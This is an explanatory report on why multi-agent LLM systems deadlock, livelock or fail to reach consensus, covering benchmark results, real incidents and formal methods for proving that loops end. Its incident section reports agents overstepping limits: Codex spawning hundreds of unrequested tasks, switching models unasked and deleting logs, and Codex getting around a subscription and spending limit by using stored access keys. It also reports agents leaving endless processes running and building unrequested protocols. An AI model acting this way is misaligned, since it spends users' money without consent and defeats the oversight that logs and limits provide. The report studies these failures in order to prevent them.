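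The randomness in a language model cannot replace a deliberate coin toss, because a model that assigns high probability to one answer may repeat it almost every time. The chance of breaking a cycle in any one round could therefore be tiny. The results in consensus theory that show agreement is possible also assume that every process follows an algorithm designed to converge. An agent instructed only to help the group agree has no such algorithm.

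### Stalled runs and wrong agreement

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents could agree on a number when they had no preference about the result. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round the agents proposed numbers, explained them and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement was valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. The experimenters counted invalid agreements and timeouts separately.

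Only 41.6% of 600 runs without any saboteurs ended in valid agreement, and most failures were stalls. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Just warning the Qwen3-14B agents that some of the others might be malicious reduced their success from 75.4% to 59.1%. Real saboteurs reduced it further, mainly by preventing agreement, and rarely led the honest agents to an invalid number. Both models are small, and current frontier models would probably do much better on such a simple task.

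Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. Classical theory guarantees that some algorithm will bring the honest agents to agreement if fewer than a third of all agents are malicious, but the language-model agents often failed to agree even well within that limit. Allowing more rounds didn't reliably help. With fifteen honest agents and two malicious ones, the honest agents agreed in four of ten runs with 10 rounds, seven of ten with 20, and two of ten with 30.

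Anand and Pappas then added an ordinary software filter that removes the highest and lowest proposals before the agents see the rest. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. Even without malicious agents, it rose from six runs in ten to all ten. The filter works because it narrows the range of numbers the agents see, however they reason about them. But it needs answers that software can sort, so it couldn't choose between three databases, and a number in the middle isn't necessarily correct.

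### When everyone acts at once

Agents can also block each other by committing at the same moment. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studies this with the dining philosophers problem, which dates from the 1960s. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat until somebody puts a fork down.

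When agents acted simultaneously and could not communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13%, presumably because they seldom all made the same move. With 20 to 30 runs per model, GPT-5.2's true rate could be the same as that of the random agents. The benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent holds two, even though an agent could still put one down. It also counts runs that reach the 30-step limit as deadlocks, so the figures include some situations that the agents might have escaped.

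Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied communication and memory for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had failed most often. One round of messages before each action made almost no difference, and 87% of runs still deadlocked. With three rounds, no runs deadlocked, and with five, 5% did. In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at once, so none can respond to a clash. More rounds let them work out who should go first. Letting the agents remember earlier steps had no detectable effect.

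An explicit rule worked as well as three rounds of discussion and required no messages. When the instructions told philosophers in even seats to take the right fork first and those in odd seats the left, deadlocks fell to zero. The equivalent in a debate is a rule about who speaks first or who gives way, such as the order of turns that ended the database debate in two moves. These tests used only one model that is no longer current, but the reason for the improvement doesn't depend on the model.

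### Agreement that lasts

Debaters that agree may not stay in agreement. Ruan and colleagues describe three agents that answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. After the agents read each other's reasoning, one switches from 17 to 13, which makes 13 the majority answer. A harness that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, which is wrong.

Ruan and colleagues therefore look for stable agreement, which requires at least α agents to give equivalent answers for β consecutive rounds. If α and β are both two, the harness accepts 13 only after that answer has kept its majority for a second round. In their protocol, Aegean, a leader sends out the task, collects answers from a majority of the agents and sends them to everyone for revision. The leader doesn't wait for the slowest agents. If it stops responding, the others time out and elect a new one.

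Ruan and colleagues prove that Aegean eventually produces a solution and that later solutions are never worse than earlier ones. The proof assumes partial synchrony and a majority of working agents. It also assumes that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. To support this last assumption, they let a weak model and a strong one exchange answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The weak model's accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, and the strong model's from 62% to 63%. These averages support the assumption as a tendency, but the proof requires it to hold every time.

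The proof shows that the leader can output a solution after two rounds of revision, but not that α agents will ever agree for β rounds, as the rule for stable agreement requires. The agents that rotate between A, B and C never would. The experiments had a five-round limit, which would end such a debate.

When the harness required two rounds of agreement instead of one, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 85% to about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy further. With five models working on Olympiad problems, accuracy levelled off at about 43% once three of them had to agree.

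### What stopping early costs

Other adaptive rules try to end a debate when more discussion would be useless. Liu and colleagues use two agents based on different models. Their harness stops the debate if the agents agree, swap answers twice in a row, or keep the same conflicting answers for two more rounds. Unresolved questions go to a vote among additional agents.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a statistical test that Abraham Wald developed for deciding when to stop collecting data. After each round, a judge model scores the agents' agreement, *s*, from 0 to 1. The harness compares how likely that score would be in a debate that has converged, *f*₁(*s*), and in one that hasn't, *f*₀(*s*), and adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

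Λ = log[*f*₁(*s*₁)/*f*₀(*s*₁)] + log[*f*₁(*s*₂)/*f*₀(*s*₂)] + …

For error rates of 5%, the harness declares consensus when the running total Λ reaches 2.94 and no consensus when it falls to −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once with consensus, while a score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93 and ends it without consensus. A score of 0.65 adds about 1.5, so two in a row are just enough for consensus. If Λ reaches neither boundary within eight rounds, the harness stops the debate and marks the result as capped.

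The table compares each rule with the same or a similar debate without it. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Stopping rule | Questions | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Cost with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable agreement (Ruan and colleagues) | GSM8K | 97% | 98% | 1,300 and 5,700 tokens |
| | Olympiad problems | 47% | 49.5% | 64,800 and 73,800 tokens |
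| Swaps and standstills (Liu and colleagues) | MMLU | 86.3% | 86.0% | 1,977 and 2,753 tokens |
| | GPQA | 54.0% | 51.5% | 3,724 and 4,180 tokens |
| Wald's test (Morandi) | GSM8K | 97.0% | 99.0% | 4 and 15 model calls |
| | MMLU | 94.2% | 93.8% | 32 and 15 model calls |

Early stopping lowers accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points here, and several of the differences are too small to mean much. The gain on GPQA is five questions. On MMLU, the agents nearly always agreed, whether they were right or wrong, so the judge's scores were uninformative. As a result, 99.5% of debates ran to the limit under Morandi's rule, which more than doubled the computation.

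Stopping early does little harm, partly because later rounds often achieve little. When Morandi's three agents voted once without debating, they scored 99.0% on GSM8K and 94.4% on MMLU, using three calls. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) found that a short, fixed-length debate was about as accurate as adaptive stopping and used fewer tokens. A designer should probably try a fixed limit of two or three rounds before building anything more elaborate.

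How the harness chooses an answer after stopping a debate also affects accuracy. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to decide both when to stop a debate and which answer to accept. With small Llama debaters, it scored 35.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The score fell to 29.4% when a majority vote chose the answer and the model decided only when to stop.

### Does forcing an end produce false consensus?

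Waiting for agents to agree doesn't protect a company from false consensus. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three models debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer. Among law questions, the share was 34.8%. A round limit can also make agents appear to agree when they don't, if the harness takes a majority vote at the deadline and reports it as the group's conclusion.

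The solution is to separate stopping from deciding. A round limit can stop the exchange without making any agent change its answer, and the harness can then report that the agents disagree. Morandi's rule does this, and Morandi suggests passing such cases to a stronger model or a human. Liu and colleagues' system always gives an answer instead, but a forced answer is least reliable when the debate fails to converge. On MMLU, the system was right 92% of the time when its two agents agreed immediately, but only 62% when the question went to the final vote.

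Unanimous mistakes need a different check, because there is no disagreement to report. Wang and colleagues ask each agent for a probability for every option and average the results. They then use a method called conformal prediction to keep every option whose average is above a threshold. They set the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the correct option is kept at least 95% of the time. If exactly one option remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it sends the question to a human.

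At the end of the debates, this rule flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. A person would have to review about 1,575 unanimous answers to find 480 mistakes. The workload varies greatly by subject. When the system stopped as soon as one option remained, it resolved 98.2% of the mathematics questions by itself but only 6.2% of the law questions. A simpler rule, which sent a question to a human whenever the leading option's average probability was below 95%, caught nearly as many of the unanimous mistakes (79.4%). The more complicated method adds a statistical guarantee, but only if the number of rounds is fixed in advance.

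Both methods need a list of options, and the guarantee also requires past questions with known answers. The account-closing ticket has neither. If the coder and the reviewer debated it, they might agree very confidently that privacy should take priority over the audit log, even though neither has the authority to decide that.

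## Which agent loops have run on unnoticed in practice?

Experiments on retry loops usually stop after a few rounds, so they can't show how long a loop would run with nobody watching. Several companies and individual users have found out by accident. Their accounts vary in quality, from a security firm's report to a blog post with inconsistent figures. Hardly any describe a generator and a verifier in the strict sense.

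### One bad entry in a ledger

The most expensive loop with a credible source appears in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which is based on field observations by Google's security investigators. A financial-services company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change the billing databases directly. According to Churchill's retelling in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), the agent came across a corrupted null value, an empty entry where the software expected data, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to outside services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

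The agent never passed the record to a person, and Churchill doesn't explain how the company caught it. Churchill, who runs a fleet of agents commercially, reports the case second-hand, citing press coverage by Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Mandiant is a better source than most because it investigates security incidents for a living, but the affected company is anonymous and outsiders can't check the figures.

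Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second, at about $3.30 each. A language model needs much longer than a quarter of a second to process a request that expensive, so a single agent making one call after another is very unlikely to have made them all. Each attempt probably set off many calls at once, so there may have been far fewer than 15,000 attempts.

The agent tried again, with no verifier involved, because the formatting tool returned an error, much like the coder who rewrites a correct solution because the harness couldn't parse it.

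A spending alert would probably have come too late. InfoQ (2026) points out that Amazon's cloud records a model call in the activity log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. If the company's provider had a similar delay, the agent had spent the whole $50,000 before any of it appeared in the billing data. The disrupted transactions may well have revealed the problem sooner.

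### Three Codex users in July

On 10 July 2026 a programmer asked OpenAI's Codex to check the user interface of one part of a product. Codex created 826 child tasks from that request and switched to a more powerful model without asking, according to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026). The work spread to servers, login systems, audits and release preparation. The programmer had set no spending limit and received no alert, and the estimated cost was $78,000.

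This was probably uncontrolled spawning rather than a loop. Codex kept finding new work that nobody had requested, whereas agents in a loop keep returning to work they have already done. Some of the child tasks were audits, so there may have been cycles of review and repair inside the run. The logs might have settled the question, but the agent deleted most of them. The user recovered about 2,550 older threads, which contain metadata but no record of what the agent did.

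Cross's article is the only detailed account, and it appeared more than two months after the run. The responses from OpenAI that Cross reports concern other incidents, and at least one detail about those is doubtful. Cross writes that OpenAI paused its training on 27 September for a review of several months, but OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives a pause from 20 September to 1 October.

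The $78,000 figure also needs caution. One group of 104 child tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens, the fragments of text that model providers charge for. Even if that group accounted for the entire $78,000, the price would have been only 53 cents per million tokens. Another Codex user paid about $7.28 per million that month, a rate at which the group's tokens would have cost just over a million dollars. Probably the harness was resending old text at a discount, or the counters were counting it more than once. Either way, the token count is not enough to calculate the bill.

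That other user describes a smaller run in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum. Codex had instructions to keep going until the work was done. When it reached the user's subscription limit, it wrote a program to buy computing directly, using access keys from a settings file. On 19 July the program made 1,917 requests, which cost about $453 and triggered three automatic card payments. Codex's request log did not show these requests because separate processes had made them, and the user found them on the billing dashboard. The July bill came to $812.47, although the organisation had set a $600 spending limit.

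The evidence here is better than for the $78,000 run because the user had a billing export. But the post describes an agent getting around a limit, which is different from looping. An agent making steady progress with a lot left to do could have run up the same bill.

A second post on the forum, *GPT-5.6*, describes something closer to a loop, though it involved only one agent. The user counted 25,000 calls, 76 restarts and no results in a single session. The suspected but unconfirmed cause was a program that couldn't keep its context stable and kept retrying, so the same large blocks of text were repeated over thousands of turns. The user had noticed a slow, sometimes blank screen and an unexpected request to log in again. The user first said that 9.31 billion tokens from a wider period had been billed, but withdrew this because 97.9% of them were repeats from a cache.

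### The $47,000 conversation

The best-known story about looping agents is also the hardest to confirm. As usually told, a company had four agents researching market data, and two of them exchanged messages for eleven days before anyone noticed the $47,000 bill.

All versions of the story seem to come from one 2025 blog post on Medium. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the post's author as Teja Kusireddy, an engineer. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a platform to prevent such failures. ZenML warns readers that the post ended by promoting this platform.

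According to ZenML's summary, agent A asked agent B for help, and B asked A for clarification. Both kept sending messages, so this was a livelock rather than a deadlock.

The bill is the least well-supported part of the story. The four weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to $25,658, which leaves $21,342 unexplained. GetOnStack also describes agents that loaded entire sets of documentation for every request and cost $1,350 a day instead of the expected $30. If that happened in the same system, the loop may not account for even the $25,658.

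Accounts of how the team found out differ as well. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, published by Data Party THU and apparently a repost of the original, describes the team watching the bill climb from week to week. In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, the dashboard stayed green and the team learned of the problem only from the monthly invoice. RapidFlow Automation says the team discovered the bill when it finally checked the dashboard. If the team did watch its costs rise sevenfold in the second week and sevenfold again in the third, it was aware of a problem, even if it didn't know the cause.

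The agents' jobs also changed in the retelling. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* reports that the Medium article mentions only "four LangChain agents" (LangChain is a toolkit for building agents), and that a news site later gave them the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary. In some later versions, the analyser and the verifier are the two that got stuck, which turns the story into a generator–verifier loop. tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* describes a different mechanism, in which each agent was confident that the conversation belonged with the other.

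A generator and a verifier could easily get stuck in an endless retry loop, and something similar may have happened to GetOnStack. But the only evidence is a claim by a company that was selling the remedy. The $47,000 figure is unconfirmed, and the verifier seems to have been added to the story later.

### Nine days of conversation

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) contains the best first-hand record of a long exchange. Researchers gave agents access to email, files and the chat service Discord, then tried four ways to make them loop.

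The first attempt to start a loop failed. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recently changed file, waited about three minutes and stopped.

For the second, Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file, so that every check would cause another change. Ash instead wrote two small programs to do this, both designed to run forever, and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed the dangers, including wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later. But it left the two existing programs running and offered to build a larger version.

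In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for a twin's and began publishing its source code so the two could compare it. Ash diagnosed the mistake exactly but didn't step in. Flux resolved the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

The fourth attempt worked because the researcher told both agents to answer each of the other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Every message required a reply, so the exchange could not end on its own. It went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens before the agents' owner intervened. During that time, the agents designed an unrequested protocol for coordinating with each other. One agent, Flux, also scheduled a task to check indefinitely for new messages from the other, Ash.

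At the $7.28 per million tokens that the Codex user paid, the 60,000 tokens used in the nine-day loop would cost 44 cents. The accounting agent spent 44 cents in about a thirtieth of a second. A loop's duration is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does, and a cheap loop can run for a very long time because nobody has a financial reason to look.

The experiment began with a false alarm. The owner of the agents saw two of them in what looked like an endless exchange, panicked and shut Flux down. But a user had been prompting them every few messages. The owner had read the messages as they arrived and still mistook a conversation that somebody wanted for a loop.

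In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had Claude manage a small shop, and in the second phase it added another agent as chief executive. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been chatting all night without being instructed to, and had drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". This is a company's anecdote about its own product, though an unflattering one.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia's public edit history shows that software agents were undoing each other's work long before language models. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, covers automated editing programs, or bots, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while a human editor reverted other humans about three times.

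Each Wikipedia bot followed its own rules, but those rules sometimes conflicted, often over which pages in different languages should link to each other. A bot typically took about a month to reverse another's edit because it had to work through a huge number of pages before returning to the same one. An editor who looked at a page on any given day would therefore have seen nothing unusual. Many of these exchanges ended only when Wikipedia moved the links between languages into a central database in 2013, which removed the source of the conflict.

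But most of the reverts may not have been conflicts. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker repeated the analysis in 2017, read the bots' stated reasons, and found that the great majority of reverts were routine maintenance and only a small part were genuine conflicts. If editors rename a page twice, for example, a bot has to replace the link that another bot correctly made after the first change. Software that counts reverts would record this as a fight, although both bots were right at the time.

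### Who found out, and how

The report closest to a generator–verifier loop is a comment under *The Hidden Cost of AI Agents*, a field report on running agents for 90 days. The comment describes an agent that reviews its finished task, finds improvements, repeats the task, and keeps doing this until the token budget is gone. The commenter connects this pattern with an incident that cost $287. The same agent was both generator and verifier, and there is no independent evidence that the incident happened.

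| Case | How long it ran | Cost | How people found out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Under an hour | About $50,000 | Not known | Investigators' report, anonymous company |
| Codex and its 826 tasks | Not known | $78,000 (estimate) | Not known | One second-hand article |
| Codex and its own program | One day | About $453 | Billing dashboard | The user's billing export |
| Codex with 76 restarts | One session | Not known | Slow and blank screen | The user's own logs |
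| Two agents asking for clarification | Eleven days | $47,000 (claimed) | Accounts differ | A company promoting a remedy |
| Ash and Flux | At least nine days | About 60,000 tokens | Researchers had set it up | First-hand experiment |
| Agent redoing its own work | Not known | $287 | Not known | Unverified comment |
| Wikipedia's bots | Up to several years | No bill | Study of the edit history | Public records, disputed meaning |

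Where the means of discovery is known, people found these loops by noticing a side effect, such as a charge or a frozen screen, or by going looking. None of the accounts describes a system that called a human because it was stuck. The triggers were mostly ordinary, and several agents were following instructions. The user who told Codex to keep going until it was done did not say when to give up, and neither did the researcher who told Ash and Flux to answer every message.

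None of the confirmed cases involves a separate verifier that kept rejecting a generator's work. This may be because such loops are still uncommon, as Macedo's catalogue suggests. Many also have a limit on attempts, and a loop that stops after ten rounds leaves no incident to report. Loops with a lenient reviewer also end early, and leave the company with a software bug to investigate rather than a runaway agent.

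Expensive failures are also more likely to become public. A reviewer agent that wastes $5 a night costs $1,825 a year, but no single invoice would prompt an investigation. An agent that spends $50,000 in an hour attracts investigators, journalists and vendors. Hou and colleagues' scan of source code avoids this bias, but it finds only loops that could happen. Cemri and colleagues didn't select their records by cost either, and needless repetition was the most common failure in them. The lack of confirmed generator–verifier incidents is therefore poor evidence that these loops are rare. It fits better with most of them being cheap or unnoticed.

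## Can an observer know that a loop will never end?

Even someone who reads every message can mistake a useful conversation for an endless loop, as the owner of Ash and Flux did. A log records only what the agents have done so far, and the next attempt could still succeed after almost any log. An observer who can also read the harness's code knows much more, because the code limits what can happen next.

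### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will finish. Suppose such a program existed, and call it H. Someone could then write a second program, D, that runs H to check whether D itself will finish, then does the opposite of the result. If H returns yes, D runs forever, and if H returns no, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

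The result matters for agents because many of them write and run programs. If a harness waits for each of the coder's programs to finish before doing anything else, no general method can determine whether the run will end. A faster computer or a cleverer model wouldn't change this, since the proof holds however H works.

Turing proved only that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. It is often possible to prove that a particular program halts, and for some harnesses it is easy. A harness that allows ten attempts and cuts each one off after a minute will finish within about ten minutes, whatever the coder's programs do. Automatic tools have proved termination for much harder cases, including Windows device drivers, though they can't decide every case and sometimes return "unknown". Harness designers have an easier job than the makers of those tools because they can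 write the loop so that the proof is simple.

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

In 1977, Leslie Lamport divided the requirements for concurrent programs into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defined both kinds exactly. It treats every run as an infinite sequence of states. If a run stops, its last state is repeated forever. A property *P* is the set of runs that satisfy it.

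*P* is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing that follows can make the run satisfy *P*. Formally, for every run outside *P* there is a number *i* such that every run with the same first *i* states is also outside *P*. *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has a continuation β that puts αβ in *P*.

The requirement that the harness eventually accept the work or escalate the case is a liveness property. The log of the account-closing ticket could contain a million rejections, and the harness might still call the manager after the next one. Even if an engineer kills the process, someone could restart it. If the harness must instead accept or escalate within ten attempts, an eleventh attempt in the log proves a violation. Theorists call a requirement with such a deadline bounded response.

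| Requirement | Can a finite log show that the harness broke it? | Can a finite log show that the harness met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually accept the work or escalate the case | No | Yes, once it has done either |
| Do so within ten attempts | Yes, when an eleventh attempt starts | Yes, once it has done either |
| Do so within an hour | Yes, when the hour is up | Yes, once it has done either |
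| Never accept code that fails a test | Yes, at the first such acceptance | Not while the run can continue |

A designer should therefore require escalation within a fixed time, such as an hour, which is simple to monitor, because no alarm can detect a violation of "eventually". A limit on attempts is not enough by itself. If the limit is ten and the agents deadlock during the third attempt, the eleventh never starts and the log never shows a violation.

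A deadline lets the harness escalate any run that has taken too long, without determining whether that run would have succeeded.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For the coder and the reviewer, the safety property is that the harness never accepts code that breaks a requirement, and the liveness property is that it eventually accepts or escalates. Both are needed, because a harness could satisfy safety by rejecting everything forever, or liveness by accepting the first draft. Proving a safety property means showing that no step can break it, while proving a liveness property such as termination means showing that some limited quantity is running out.

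### Proving that a loop must end

In 1949, Turing described the standard method for proving that a program terminates. A ranking function assigns a value to every state of the program, and one then proves that every step lowers this value. The values must come from a well-founded order, in which no sequence can fall forever. The whole numbers from zero upwards are well-founded, but the positive fractions are not, because 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on fall without end. A coder that halved the remaining error in every round would therefore never finish, even though it improved each time.

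In a loop with a limit of ten attempts, the number of attempts left is a ranking function. It falls by one with each attempt, and the harness stops when it reaches zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a loop with a limit of *m* attempts stops after at most *m*, whatever generator and verifier it uses, as long as every call ends. The proof doesn't cover a call that hangs, so the harness also needs a timeout on each call. The proof also excludes time spent waiting for human approval, since a limit on the machine's work can't make a person answer.

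The proof works for any model because it treats the model's output as an arbitrary choice and has to hold for every possible output. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a system called AgentVerify that takes the same approach, representing the harness as a finite-state machine and the language model as an oracle that may give any answer. This avoids having to predict the model, but it also means the proof can't rely on the model usually performing well, so a reviewer that accepts 99% of correct work is treated the same as one that rejects everything.

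Designers can separate the limits that guarantee an end from the rules meant to use the time well. In *Don't Regenerate, Debug*, the harness sets a time limit and allows at most 240 agent turns per session, 600 turns per task and five rounds of repair. Other rules adapt the schedule to how well the repair seems to be going. The loop would still end without these adaptive rules, because the fixed limits don't depend on judging progress.

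A count of attempts proves that the loop ends, but not that the work improves. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs database queries written by language models and uses the number of rule violations in a query as its ranking function. Ordinary software counts these violations by checking each query against a list of rules, for example that every column it mentions exists. The harness accepts a proposed repair only if the count falls, no violation that an earlier repair removed comes back, and the model has changed only the parts it was allowed to change. Otherwise, the harness keeps the old query and asks the model again.

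In one of the paper's examples, a query should find the district of the account linked to order 33333. The model added the missing link between two tables but deleted the condition that selected the order. The database would have run this query without an error and returned the district of every account. The harness rejected the repair because the model was not allowed to change the condition, and the model's next proposal was correct.

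A query that starts with five violations can go through at most five accepted repairs, because each one lowers the count by at least one. Rejected proposals don't lower the count, so the model could keep making bad proposals forever. Guo and colleagues therefore limit the number of proposals allowed for each accepted repair. The ranking function is then the pair (violations left, proposals left), compared by the first number and, when that is tied, by the second. With two violations and a limit of three proposals, the slowest successful run goes through (2, 3), (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3), (1, 2), (1, 1), and the sixth proposal removes the last violation. The second number can rise only when the first falls, so the pair can't keep falling forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a similar pair for pipelines in which a later failure reopens finished work.

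The method seems to improve results as well as guarantee that the loop ends. Across more than 3,000 test cases, it fixed 77.8% of the errors that remained when a model received only the database's error messages, and it needed less than half as many rounds. But a query can satisfy every rule and still answer the wrong question. Requiring the count to fall at every step can also rule out good work. Such a rule might well have rejected the tenth version of the museum website, which discarded nine rounds of refinements.

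Counting defects does not prove that a loop will end unless the harness requires the count to fall. If the harness accepts every revision, the count can rise as easily as it falls, because models often make work worse. Wu and colleagues ran five fixed rounds of repair on school mathematics problems with a fairly accurate verifier, and the share of valid solutions fell from 72.7% to 9.7%.

### What fairness assumes

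Some proofs of termination need an assumption about which events will eventually be processed. Suppose the harness escalates a ticket by queuing a message to the manager. New coding jobs have priority and keep arriving, so the message never leaves the queue and the ticket never reaches a person, even though the instruction to escalate is correct.

A fairness assumption rules this out. Weak fairness means that an action that stays possible from some point on eventually happens. Strong fairness means that an action that becomes possible infinitely often eventually happens, even if it doesn't stay possible. This covers cases such as sending the message through a service that keeps failing and recovering. Weak fairness is a reasonable assumption if the queue always serves the oldest message first and each job ahead of the message finishes.

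Fairness is much harder to justify for a language model's choices. It means assuming that if a reviewer could accept on any attempt, it eventually will. This assumption fails when the chance of acceptance shrinks quickly enough from one attempt to the next. Fairness also sets no deadline, so an acceptance after ten years would satisfy it.

Researchers prove liveness less often than safety, and *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of formally verified consensus protocols, reports a substantial gap. Work on language-model agents shows the same pattern. *Token Coherence* (2026) checked a protocol that keeps agents' copies of shared documents consistent, and found no deadlocks in the roughly 2,400 states explored with three agents. It did not check a liveness property, and the argument that a waiting agent eventually gets its document depends on weak fairness. According to *Toward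 Safe LLM Agents* (2026), most verification of agents covers a single agent's plans, and no study offers a general method for multi-agent systems.

### Livelock as a cycle

A model checker is a program that explores every state reachable in a simplified description of a system. A livelock appears there as a cycle of states in which no useful work gets done. Spin, a well-known model checker, can search for these non-progress cycles. The designer describes the system in a language called Promela and puts a progress label on the states where useful work gets done. The manual page for Promela's *progress* label defines it as a requirement that every infinite run visit the marked state infinitely often.

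Spin searches for violations with the formula <>[] np_. The term np_ is true when no process is in a state marked as progress, [] means "always" and <> means "eventually". The formula describes a run that makes no progress from some point on.

For a harness that handles one ticket after another, the designer could mark the state in which the harness closes a ticket, whether by acceptance or escalation. If the harness has no limit on attempts, Spin would find the cycle in which the coder submits and the reviewer rejects. If the harness escalates after ten failed attempts, every cycle passes through the marked state and the check succeeds.

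The meaning of the check depends on where the designer puts the label. If the label marks the submission of a new version, the endless exchange counts as progress and Spin reports no fault. The search also doesn't account for probability, so Spin would report the cycle however rarely the reviewer rejected a submission. An exhaustive search gives mathematical certainty, but only about the description. If the real harness resets its attempt counter after a crash and the description leaves this out, the result doesn't apply.

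### What a repeated state proves

A repeated state is sometimes enough to prove that a run will never end. The three agents choosing a database returned to A, B and C in the fourth round. Their rule was deterministic, meaning that the same state always led to the same next state, so they would repeat the same three rounds forever.

This argument holds only if the full state repeats, meaning everything that can affect the next step. For AI agents, that includes their context windows, the files they can read, undelivered messages and the harness's counters. If the coder's fourth version of a program matches its second, the full state has not repeated, because the conversation now contains two more objections, and the extra text might lead the coder to notice the contradiction. A loop with an attempt counter can never repeat its full state, because the counter changes with each attempt.

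Any deterministic system with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat a state. In principle, an observer could wait to see which happens. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of only 1,000 tokens, so the wait could exceed any budget.

Random outputs weaken the argument further. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), give an example of two processes in which either of two events can happen next from the same state. Similarly, a language model that samples its outputs can give different replies from the same state. A repeated state therefore shows that the agents can repeat the cycle, but not that they must.

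Suppose the harness starts a fresh coder in every round with the same ticket and the same notes, so that everything relevant repeats. Assume also that the chance of leaving the cycle, *q*, is the same on each pass. After *n* passes without an exit, the 95% upper confidence limit for *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 26% after ten passes and 3% after a hundred. If *q* were 3%, the run would leave the cycle after about 34 more passes on average. A hundred repeats are therefore a very good reason to stop the run, but they can't show that *q* is zero.

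An observer who knows the task can sometimes prove that a loop will never end, which the log alone can't establish. On the account-closing ticket, the two requirements contradict each other. If the reviewer never wrongly accepts, and the harness has neither a limit nor a way to call a person, the loop can't end. Someone who knew all this could prove it before the first attempt. The proof fails if the reviewer occasionally accepts broken code, because the loop would then eventually end.

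### Detecting that everyone has gone quiet

A run can also fail silently when every agent has finished its turn and is waiting for a message that none of them will send. If one harness handles all the messages, it can detect that no agent is working and no message is in transit. Detection is harder when the agents run on different machines and no single process tracks all the agents and messages.

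Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (1980), solved this problem for systems in which one initial message sets off all the others. An idle agent starts work again only when it receives a message, and every message eventually gets a short signal in return. A common version of their method has three rules:

1. When a message wakes an agent, the agent holds back its signal to the sender, who becomes its parent.
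2. When an agent that already has a parent receives another message, it signals that sender at once.
3. When an agent is idle and has received signals for all the messages it sent, it signals its parent and has no parent until another message wakes it.

The example pipeline has a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. The last three columns show how many of each sender's messages still lack a signal at the end of the step. That number is always zero for the tester and the reviewer.

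| What happens | Messages so far | Signals so far | Harness | Planner | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness gives the planner a task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The planner asks the coder for a program | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. The planner asks the tester for tests | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4. The coder sends the reviewer a draft | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
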